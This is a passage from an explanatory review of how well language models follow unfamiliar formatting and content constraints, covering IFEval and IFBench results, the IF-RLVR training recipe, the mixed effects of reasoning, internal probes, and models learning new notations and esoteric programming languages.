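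The second experiment left out one of four categories of constraint from training at a time. Removing the constraints on length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing those on letter case or layout barely affected it, and the model still scored 89.65. The model may have had little left to learn about case and layout, since it already scored 82.9% and 94.2% on them before this training and was weakest on length and keywords. This makes the result weak evidence that a model can learn case and layout from practice with other constraints. The score also covers all of IFEval, not just the missing category, which dilutes the effect of removing it.

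The starting model in both experiments had already been fine-tuned on all 25 IFEval templates, so no left-out category was really unseen, and its training had probably included some of the left-out values too. A cleaner test would start from a model without that fine-tuning.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained on all 29 IFTrain templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval templates. Similarly, training on IFEval's templates in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data mainly improved IFEval scores. However, every run in the third experiment included the IFTrain templates, many of which resemble those in IFBench, and these may already have provided most of the improvement on IFBench that IFEval's templates could add.

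The experiments show that a model does better on the values and templates it has practiced, even when the test stays the same. They can't show how much of the drop from 81.1 to 25.5 comes from unfamiliar constraints, because the first two measured only IFEval and the third didn't train on IFBench's constraints. A more direct experiment would train a model on IFBench's 58 templates and test it on new prompts. A score of 95 would mean the constraints had been hard mostly because they were unfamiliar, while a score of 60 would mean many are hard even with practice.

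### Scores since 2025

Developers have since done something similar without the controls. IFBench, IFTrain and the verifiers are all public, and scores have risen sharply. In late November 2026, *IFBench Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, listed Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%.

None of the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is among these three, so any that the company has tested scored 82.9% or lower. Grok 4.3 was already available in June. The ranking therefore differs a good deal from rankings of general ability.

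Artificial Analysis's figures are not exactly comparable with those from 2025, because it uses 294 single-turn prompts, runs each five times and applies loose scoring. These choices can shift a score by several points, but they can't explain a rise from below 50 to above 80.

Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index in June because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. Models' scores can be this close together while still well below 100%. The remaining failures may come from constraints that are still too hard for every leading model, though some could be verifier errors. For example, a program can miscount syllables because English spelling doesn't reliably indicate pronunciation.

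The rise shows that language models can follow most of these constraints. Even Liquid AI's small model scores almost three times as high as the Tülu 3 DPO model. The rise also shows that models have become better at unfamiliar constraints, but only to the extent that IFBench's constraints are still unfamiliar to them.

One template is in both the training and test lists, and several other training templates closely resemble test templates, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the two sets as separate.

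| Training template in IFTrain | Test template in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in the nth sentence, as its mth word | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Never repeat a word | Repeat no word more than N times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

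For a model trained on IFTrain, the first pair involves at most a new value, and the others are new templates in a known category. Such training is legitimate and may well teach useful skills, but the test is now closer to the training data than it was in 2025, so the same score is weaker evidence of generalization than it would have been then.

Results on other tests suggest that the benefits of IFTrain may be fairly narrow. *LIFT* introduces a test in which the model drafts a document, usually with constraints that apply to single sections, such as a paragraph in German. Training on IFTrain barely improved scores on this test. The constraints are mostly familiar kinds, so the model failed to apply what it had practiced in one setting to another.

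The same test includes prompts where every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFEval and IFBench. No model averaged above 0.85 on these prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.65, compared with 0.96 and 0.88 when the constraints applied to sections. Part of the score comes from a judge model that agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 of 0.73), so some of the recorded failures may be judge errors. Such errors can't be the main reason for the drop, because the same judge scored both kinds of prompts.

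Better general reasoning could also have raised IFBench scores. A model that works through a draft before answering can count letters and fix mistakes, which would help explain o3's early lead. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems alone, with a verifier that checked only the final answer. The models' average success on IFBench rose by 1.6 and 3.2 points.

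When Wei and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt, however, the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 3.7 and 6.7 points. The models had become more consistent on some prompts but no longer succeeded on others. Training in mathematics thus raised the average without increasing the number of constraints the models could meet at all. They ran each training setup only once, so the smaller changes could be partly due to chance.

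The models could also have been trained on the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes this more plausible for public tests in general, but its evidence is not specific to IFBench. Memorizing the prompts would help less here than in a quiz, since IFBench has no reference answers. To train on passing responses, a developer would first have to generate responses and keep those that pass the public verifier.

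One remedy is to keep the prompts private. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out test sets more weight in its September index "to prevent gaming". Private prompts are not enough for testing constraints, because a set built from IFBench's public templates would still favor models that had trained on those templates. Testers also need new templates, which stop being new once developers start training on them.

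### New instructions for describing speech

IFBench has few formats in the strict sense. The closest is a template with fixed labels for an answer, a conclusion and a future outlook. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes more such formats. In this test, models listen to a recording and describe how the person speaks, for example their accent, mood or pace.

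Most of the training instructions in their dataset require a description in prose. To test generalization, the researchers wrote 36 instructions that differ in wording and required output. Some give a template in YAML (a notation for structured data) or as a Python dictionary, and others require strict JSON, tags, a rating on a numeric scale or a limited number of words. They paired each instruction with two recordings from each of 16 speakers, for a total of 1,152 responses per model. A judge model then scored every response from 1 to 10. The table shows the mean scores for some of the models.

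| Model | Prose | Key-value templates | Tags and lists | Very short commands | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 7.26 | 3.34 | 4.12 | 6.39 | 7.47 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.27 | 4.00 | 5.63 | 5.84 | 6.96 |
| Voxtral-Small | 5.43 | 7.68 | 7.30 | 3.46 | 5.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.08 | 8.89 | 9.07 | 7.89 | 7.72 |
| MOSS-Audio | 8.00 | 8.57 | 8.34 | 8.39 | 8.33 |

Audio-Flamingo-3 and Qwen2-Audio did well on prose but much worse when they had to fill in a template. Voxtral-Small showed the opposite pattern and did worst on very short commands. A single average would hide these differences, so a developer who needs JSON from an audio model can't rely on its overall instruction-following score.

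The JSON and YAML syntax in this test is common on the web, and only its use for describing voices was unusual. The judge rated how well the response followed the instruction as a whole and did not run a parser, so a response with a missing bracket could still get a good score. Nobody outside the developers of the five models in the table can say for certain whether the models' training included similar templates.

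The comparison is cleaner for SALMONN, an audio model that Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned themselves on six kinds of description per recording. Its mean score on instructions for those six kinds rose from 7.50 to 8.62. On unseen instructions, its score rose from 7.45 to 8.28 for tags and lists and from 6.30 to 6.69 for prose, but fell from 6.90 to 6.67 for very short commands. Scores stayed at about 7.67 for persona prompts and about 7.86 for key-value templates, so practice with varied prose instructions neither improved nor harmed the model's ability to fill in a template.

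## What makes the skill carry over to new constraints

Fine-tuning on IFEval's templates did not measurably help the small Tülu 3 model with unfamiliar constraints, possibly because the data repeated too few instructions too many times. If so, developers should add new kinds of instruction to the training data instead of more examples of the old ones.

### Rewriting strings of letters

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) tested this idea on a task simple enough to control completely. The model is given a rewrite rule and a string of letters, and must replace the first occurrence of the rule's left side with its right side. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a longer paper on the same experiments, gives the example iss → art, which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because only the first "iss" changes, and leaves "canada"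 unchanged. The rule acts as the instruction and the string as the input, so the researchers could vary each separately.

They trained small models from scratch on one million examples, then tested them on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training data. Since the number of training examples was fixed, more rules meant fewer examples of each. For instance, 100 rules would get 10,000 examples each, while 100,000 rules would get ten each.

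Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new ones, despite thousands of examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came suddenly, at around 400 rules. This is likely because a model can memorize a few rules one by one, but with hundreds of them it is easier to learn the general operation. Zhang and colleagues offer no theory that predicts the threshold, so there is no reason to expect the same number in other models or tasks.

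The researchers also tried rules that did not always apply. When a rule did not apply, the model had to return the string unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged. If half the rules in a test do not apply, such a model scores 50% without following any instructions.

Training on many rules was not enough when the rules were all of one kind. In one experiment, the letters in the training rules followed one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated block (abcabc), or a block and its mirror image (abccba). Models trained on a single pattern scored zero on rules with looser patterns or none, and combining the two kinds of repetition did not help. Models trained on all three patterns generalized, provided they had seen more than 500 rules.

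In real training data, some instructions are also far more common than others. With 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules fell steeply once a few rules made up most of the examples. With 10,000 or more, the imbalance did little harm, presumably because enough of the rarer rules still appeared.

Unlike language models, these small models had not been pretrained. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model from 2023, on the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and encrypting the new word by shifting its letters through the alphabet. Training on more varied instructions again improved results on new ones. When trained on few instructions, the model could handle only sentences with nothing to replace.

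*Only-IF* also trained Mistral 7B (2024) to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). To apply this one to (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognize that a stands for 2x + 5 and b for 3y − 6. With the number of training examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules raised accuracy on rules the model had not seen.

### Variety in ordinary training data

The same paper compares mixtures of real fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues started with UltraInteract, a collection of problems in mathematics, code and logic, then added either more of it or general instructions from another collection, either OpenOrca or Alpaca. The table shows Mistral 7B's average scores on IFEval. The mixed sets contain 10,000 general examples in the first row and 20,000 in the others.

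| Training examples in total | UltraInteract only | With OpenOrca | With Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 42.3 | 33.0 |

Four times as much UltraInteract data made no difference to the IFEval score, but general instructions raised it at every size. The general instructions may have helped because they were closer to the test, rather than because they added variety. IFEval's prompts are mostly everyday writing tasks, which are closer to general instructions than to mathematics problems.

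An experiment with code avoids this problem because the added data was less like the test. A code model trained on 20,000 programming examples scored an average of 64.2% on programming tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with Alpaca's general instructions raised the score to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% of a model trained on 75,000 programming examples. Replacing 5,000 instead eliminated most of the gain. The differences are small, and 67.1% was the best score among several mixtures, so the true benefit is probably lower.

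*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of variety from that of quantity more cleanly. The researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They call these formats, although they are types of question rather than rules for the layout of the answer. Their model, GLM4-9B, initially solved 12.1% of the questions in all four versions. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left the share at 12.1%. The share rose to 17.0% after the same amount of training with 30% of the questions in all four versions, and to 17.8% when the researchers chose the questions on which the model had been least consistent.

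The amount of training was the same here, so variety must explain the difference. However, Liu and colleagues tested the model only on the four types of question it had practiced. Their result shows that a model needs practice with several types to do well on all of them, but not that this practice would help with a fifth type.

### Practice that carried over only in part

*From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model follows constraints it was not trained on. The researchers took 1,467 instructions, added constraints from IFEval to each, mostly three to five, and had Llama 2 13B respond. Where a verifier found broken constraints, GPT-3.5 corrected the response one constraint at a time. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the corrected responses. In a second version, they also used DPO to train it to prefer the final correction to the earlier drafts.

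They tested both versions on FollowBench and on CELLO, a Chinese test of complex instructions. Almost none of the constraints in these tests appear in IFEval.

| Llama 2 13B | IFEval | FollowBench, total | FollowBench, mixed constraints | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.9 | 42.0 | 25.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 46.2 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 56.1 |
| With DPO | 48.2 | 42.8 | 36.5 | 44.2 |

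The IFEval score rose by 18 points with DPO, but the FollowBench total rose by less than one point. He et al. nevertheless conclude that their method generalizes well. The model did score higher on CELLO and on FollowBench instructions that mix several kinds of constraint, which supports their conclusion. But since the FollowBench total barely moved, the model probably got worse in some of the other FollowBench categories.

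The model may have learned to handle several constraints at once without learning much about new kinds. Two further tests fit this reading. On new wordings and values of the practiced constraints, the share of constraints it met rose from 42.3% to 55.7%. On prompts with six or seven constraints, more than it had seen in training, the share rose from 40.2% to 53.1%. The skill carried over much less reliably to new kinds of constraint. A training set built from IFEval's templates also has far fewer rules than the hundreds that the string-rewriting models needed.

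An earlier experiment in the same paper compared training on single constraints with training on combinations. Llama 2 13B's average on FollowBench fell from 32.6 to 30.2 after training mostly on instructions with one constraint, but rose to 33.6 after training mostly on instructions with more than three constraints.

### The IF-RLVR recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues combined these ideas in a method called IF-RLVR (RLVR for instruction following). They began by writing the 29 IFTrain templates and a verifier for each. Many cover basic skills that models lacked, such as copying part of the prompt, or copying it and then changing something. They then added IFEval's 25 templates with a wider range of values, for a total of 54.

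A program then builds each prompt by drawing an instruction from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and attaching one to six constraints. It uses a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory prompts. Most of the experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

The model then writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the verifiers check every constraint. The reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints is

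r = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

where v is the verifier's result for a constraint, and m and w are a multiplier and a weight that let developers make some constraints count for more. Suppose a prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, no commas and the word "pillow" three times. If all multipliers and weights are 1, a response that meets two of these constraints earns 2 points out of 3. This partial credit is useful because a model may rarely meet every constraint at first.

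The last step is to update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the responses to a prompt with each other. Each response gets an advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 responses earn 3 points, eight earn 2 and four earn 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. GRPO then makes the best responses, which have an advantage of 1.41, more likely and the worst, which have an advantage of −1.41, less likely. Training for 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

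Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. Combining templates adds variety without requiring new ones, since 54 templates form 1,431 pairs and 24,804 sets of three, minus those that conflict. That may be why the method works with so few templates, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

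The next table shows the results for the Tülu 3 DPO model and for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that the researchers trained to reason before answering. They break the scores down for four of IFBench's seven categories.

| Test or category | Tülu 3 DPO | Tülu 3 DPO after IF-RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B base after IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 53.7 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
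| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher IFBench scores, 45.9 and 54.7. By either set of figures, the improvement is much larger than any that Tülu 3's own training achieved on unseen constraints. But some IFTrain templates closely resemble IFBench's, so the improvement probably overstates how well the skill would carry over to a newly invented constraint.

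Training on more than one type of conversation also helped. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained Qwen model, passed 45.9% of IFBench's single-turn prompts after training only on single-turn prompts, and 34.7% after training only on conversations in which the user asks for a rewrite. After training on a mix of the two, it passed 54.8%, although its IFEval score was 2.5 points lower than with single-turn training alone.

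The difficulty of the training instructions is another factor. In *SEIF*, one copy of a model learns to write harder instructions while another learns to follow them. The writer's reward is the share of constraints the follower breaks, provided the instruction is valid. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 78.6, compared with 75.9 when the writer stayed fixed. On two other tests, CFBench and FollowBench, the fixed writer also produced less than half of the improvement. The harder instructions may also have been more varied, so these results do not separate the effect of difficulty from that of variety. The rewards came from a frozen copy of the follower, which may share its mistakes.

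### GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

IF-RLVR's results could be due to its prompts or to GRPO. To find out which, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the same 31,751 prompts with either GRPO or DPO. For the DPO examples, they collected responses from five models and paired responses that met every constraint with responses that broke at least one.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
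|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better in every comparison, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the test. When training started from the DPO model, it led by 10 points on IFEval but only 1.3 on IFBench. The IFBench gap is about four of 300 prompts and could easily be chance. The training prompts drew on IFEval's templates, so GRPO's large lead was on constraints the model had practiced, and such a lead need not carry over to unseen ones.

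Further DPO training raised the Tülu 3 DPO model's IFBench score by almost four points but barely changed its IFEval score. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have missed the improvement.

The comparison probably understates what GRPO can do. With the full recipe, the same starting model reached 44.6 on IFBench instead of 30.6. One likely reason is that DPO needs a ready-made response that meets every constraint, and even the best of the five models produced one for only 26% of the prompts. Among the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% to prompts with five, so the shared training set consisted largely of easy prompts. GRPO can also learn from harder prompts, because it can use the model's own partly successful responses.

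### Reasoning before the answer

Writing out intermediate steps before answering could help a model meet constraints, for example by letting it revise a draft. Pyatkin and colleagues encouraged base models to do this during IF-RLVR by using a chat template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's message. The table compares these models with ones that had already been post-trained.

| Model family | IFBench, base | IFBench, post-trained | IFEval, base | IFEval, post-trained |
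|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 44.6 | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.7 | 45.9 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 70.4 | 74.5 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning improves generalization. The base models scored higher on IFBench, but besides reasoning, they also differed from the others in not having been through post-training and in having a limit of 10,240 tokens per response, five times the usual one. For OLMo 2, the advantage was only two points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's lower score in this table also does not show that it needed to start from a base model, because it reached 54.8 with a better mix of conversations.

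Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found the opposite on IFEval, where 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints when told to think step by step before answering. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The drops were much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% with its reasoning mode on, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3% against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from asking a model to reason in a way it was not trained for.

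Li and colleagues also read the responses to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped the model produce valid JSON and meet requests such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and forgot a simple condition, or added something helpful that broke a constraint, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

They then trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason. This raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% it achieved without reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.8% with the classifier, compared with 57.7% when it always reasoned and 63.6% when it never did.

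*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) explains much of the conflict between the results. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so the study could compare the two modes using identical weights and prompts. In five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the IFEval score by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. But 10 to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse, and these gains and losses partly cancelled out in the average.

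The changes depended on the kind of constraint. The table shows, in percentage points, how reasoning changed the share of constraints met by Qwen3 and four Hunyuan models from Tencent.

| Kind of constraint | Examples | Qwen3, pooled | Hunyuan, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Number of words, frequency of a letter | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | No commas, all lowercase, exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
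| Neutral | JSON, required keywords, number of sentences | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in that column partly results from the sorting. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. All four showed the same split, but reasoning raised the overall scores of three of them and left the fourth unchanged.

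Part of the harm comes from reasoning making some answers longer, since each extra sentence is another chance to include a forbidden comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on precision constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This gives only a rough idea of length's effect, because these pairs exclude the cases in which reasoning changed the length most.

This split could explain why reasoning looked harmful on IFEval and helpful on IFBench. Nine of IFEval's 25 templates are in the precision group and only five are in the planning group, while IFBench contains many constraints that need counting or planning. The category scores for IF-RLVR fit this explanation. The Qwen base model, which reasoned, scored 34 points higher than the Tülu 3 model on sentences and 19 higher on words, but only 4 higher on formats. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.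 A proper test would turn reasoning on and off in one model on IFBench, but Senthil Kumar used only IFEval.

The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped models put a response in quotation marks, but it made the Qwen3 models worse at this. They also found that reasoning helped with JSON, but Qwen3 showed no consistent change there.

Newer models do not always benefit from reasoning either. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of tasks that involve single characters, compared Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B with and without reasoning. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma on four tasks it already did nearly perfectly, and it made Qwen worse at recognizing palindromes. A model that already succeeds has little to gain from extra steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.

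### Signals inside the model

A general ability to follow constraints might leave the same trace in a model's internal states whatever the constraint. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for one with a probe, a simple classifier used to predict from those states whether the response will comply. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen compliant case higher than a randomly chosen non-compliant one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

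The probe scored about 0.7 to 0.9 on new requests with familiar types of constraint. It scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, on types absent from its training, even when the researchers used 25 types. Models that have practiced only a few templates show a similar pattern.

A general signal may still exist. Twenty-five types may be too few for a probe to find it, just as 25 rules were far too few for the string-rewriting models, and a simple classifier could miss a complicated pattern. But a developer could not rely on such a probe to warn users when a response to an unfamiliar constraint is about to fail. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal states helped somewhat in estimating a model's uncertainty but remained inadequate in more complex cases.

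*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar limit in predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model will obey. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 0.97, 17 points better than a prediction from surface features of the prompt. When the conflict involved a category of constraint that the probe had not been trained on, its predictions were about as accurate as chance. Choosing between two instructions differs from complying with one, so this result is not a replication.

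Probes can show that information is present, but not that it affects the response. Senthil Kumar tested for an effect with activation patching. The method starts with a prompt for which the model meets a constraint in one mode and breaks it in the other. It copies part of the internal state from the successful run into the failing run while the model is still processing the prompt, then lets the model write a new response.

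At least one such change repaired the response in 52% of 156 cases for precision constraints and 31% of 59 cases for planning constraints. The two groups are not directly comparable, because reasoning was on for the precision failures and off for the planning failures. Still, the difference suggests that following a rule such as "no commas" often depends on how the model processes the prompt, while meeting a word count depends more on the steps it writes afterward. A probe applied only to the prompt would miss those steps.

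## The cold-start problem for new formats

Practice carries over best to constraints that resemble the practiced ones, but a user can also invent a format that resembles very little. For example, a user who wants tips for better sleep might ask for each tip between tildes, with its priority from 1 to 3 in curly brackets:

```
~Keep the bedroom dark~{1}
```

A model faces a cold start when it has no examples of a new format and almost never produces it by chance. This is a problem at test time, when the model has to write the format correctly without an example in its training data or the prompt. It is also a problem during reinforcement learning, because a model that never produces the format never earns a reward for it and so has nothing to learn from.

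Researchers use the term "cold start" inconsistently. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* to programming languages too new to have much training data. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) use it in *METIS-SPECS* for a remedy, the warm-up training that comes before reinforcement learning.

### Descriptions, demonstrations and grammars

At test time, the prompt can supply some of what training did not. InstructCTG, a 2023 method from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, gives an early estimate of how much a description of the constraint and a few examples each contribute. They trained a model on constraints stated in words, and half of the training prompts also included five demonstrations, each pairing a constraint with a text that meets it. The model therefore learned to work with or without demonstrations.

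In one experiment, the researchers left all length constraints out of the training and then asked for texts of a given length. The model complied 82% of the time when given only a description of the constraint and 88% with five demonstrations, compared with 65% for the model they started from. On the held-out constraints of slant, humor and politeness, removing the demonstrations lowered scores by about four points, while training without putting the constraints into words lowered them by 16 to 22 points. With both demonstrations and verbal descriptions, the model came within about a point of one fine-tuned on those constraints.

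The descriptions could be short because the model already knew what politeness is. The tilde format has no everyday name, so a description has to define all of it. A grammar does this exactly, with rules for what may stand where:

```
list     ::= tip+
tip      ::= "~" text "~{" priority "}"
priority ::= "1" | "2" | "3"
```

The sign ::= means "consists of", the plus sign means "one or more", and the vertical bar means "or". Another rule would define text as any characters except a tilde.

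A model that has never seen a notation has probably seen many grammars, because computer science textbooks print them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, tried to use this with OpenAI's Codex. They tested notations for calendar requests, questions about US geography and a world of toy blocks. In early trials, putting the full grammar before the examples did not improve results. They then gave each of the 16 to 32 examples a small grammar containing only the rules its answer used. For a new request, such as a meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3 p.m., the model first wrote the rules the answer was likely to need and then wrote the answer.

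This raised the share of correct programs from 60.7% to 67.1% for geography, from 46.4% to 50.8% for the calendar and from 29.3% to 34.8% for the blocks. When the researchers supplied the right small grammar themselves, the shares rose to 95.7%, 80.0% and 73.9%. Choosing the rules therefore seems to have been harder than applying them, although a grammar that contains "Wednesday" and no other day also gives away part of the answer. The largest gain without this help, from 63.3% to 90.8%, came on geography questions that needed new functions, since a grammar can list functions that none of the examples use.

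### Notations that models learn from a guide

Later models can learn a whole notation from the prompt, at least if it is easy to read. Al Mazrouei (2025) invented Anka, a language for processing tables of data, and taught it to models with a guide of about 100 lines. A typical instruction is "FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, wrote Anka programs that parsed 99.9% of the time. It solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python. On tasks with several steps, it solved all ten in Anka and six in Python.

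These results are probably too favorable. Both overall figures match the average over 80 of the 100 tasks, so they appear to leave out the 20 that Al Mazrouei wrote to trigger common errors. A task also counted as solved if five of ten attempts were right. Although nobody had trained a model on Anka, many of its keywords, such as SELECT, WHERE and LEFT JOIN, come from SQL, a database language that is common on the web.

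A tester can avoid borrowed keywords by generating grammars at random. *RELIC* (2025) shows how quickly the number of possible grammars grows. In its simplest form, each rule replaces a symbol with two other symbols or with one token. With n symbols and t tokens, there are at least

2^(n³ + nt − 2n)

different grammars. Five symbols and five tokens already allow 2^140, or about 10^42, so a model has almost certainly never seen the one in its prompt. It may still have seen many that work in much the same way.

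Without a guide, even large models can fail completely on real but rare languages. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models of up to 756 billion parameters wrote no valid programs on two test sets for FORM, a language for manipulating formulas. On a third set, whose tasks depended less on FORM's own idioms, GLM-5.3 solved 46.9%.

Output with valid syntax can also fail to do what the task requires. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 specialized languages, for fields from circuit design to chemistry, without examples in the prompt. On average, 31.4% of the outputs had valid syntax, but only 11.6% did what the task required. The choice of language explained 77% of the variation in correctness and the choice of model only 8%. The study did not test closed frontier models, and including them might have narrowed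 the differences between languages. On five of the languages, letting the models look up reference material and revise their answers raised correctness by 16 points.

Shen and colleagues measured the value of documentation and feedback separately, using Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language that Huawei released in June 2024. The table shows the percentage of 155 tasks that each model solved.

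| Model | Unaided | One search of the manual | Up to five searches | Manual and test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

A smaller, 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Cangjie code solved 34.8%, less than DeepSeek did after a single search. The difference in size gives the manual an advantage in this comparison. Claude's 45.2% suggests that it had already seen some Cangjie and so was not a true cold start.

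In the last column, the models worked for up to 15 turns and could check their programs against public tests, so part of the improvement may come from fixing ordinary mistakes in logic. Still, removing either the test runs or the search function lowered Qwen3-Max's score to 53.6%.

An example in the prompt can matter even more than the manual. When DeepSeek was asked to repair a Cangjie program with a single bug, its unaided solutions compiled 71.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% when it wrote a program from scratch. A repair leaves most of the program unchanged, so this doesn't show that one example teaches the model the language. But a user who pastes in a finished list of tips and asks for changes gives the model a much easier job than one who only describes the tildes.

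### Esoteric programming languages

Programmers have also designed some languages to be difficult. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a strip of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play.

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models the full documentation for these three languages and two others, Befunge-98 and Unlambda. The 80 problems per language were ordinary exercises, and the best models solved all of them in Python. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 6.2% in a single attempt from the documentation alone. Adding three solved examples raised the average by less than one percentage point. The best result with any method was 11.2%, for GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of error messages.

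More attempts did not help much either. Where a model had solved nothing in one attempt, it still solved nothing in eight, except for a single Unlambda problem.

The errors show two different difficulties. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, and its Shakespeare programs had characters speak before they were introduced. This is a cold start in the strict sense, because the model had not picked up the syntax from the documentation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid, but many of them produced wrong results.

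Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), makes this hard to accept as the whole explanation. It used the same problems in four of the languages but ran the models as agents. Each model worked inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools and returns the results. The model could edit files, run programs without limit and submit each solution up to three times.

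GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems, including every one in Whitespace, where it had previously solved none. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker agents gained much less, and Kimi K2.5 reached only 11.3%.

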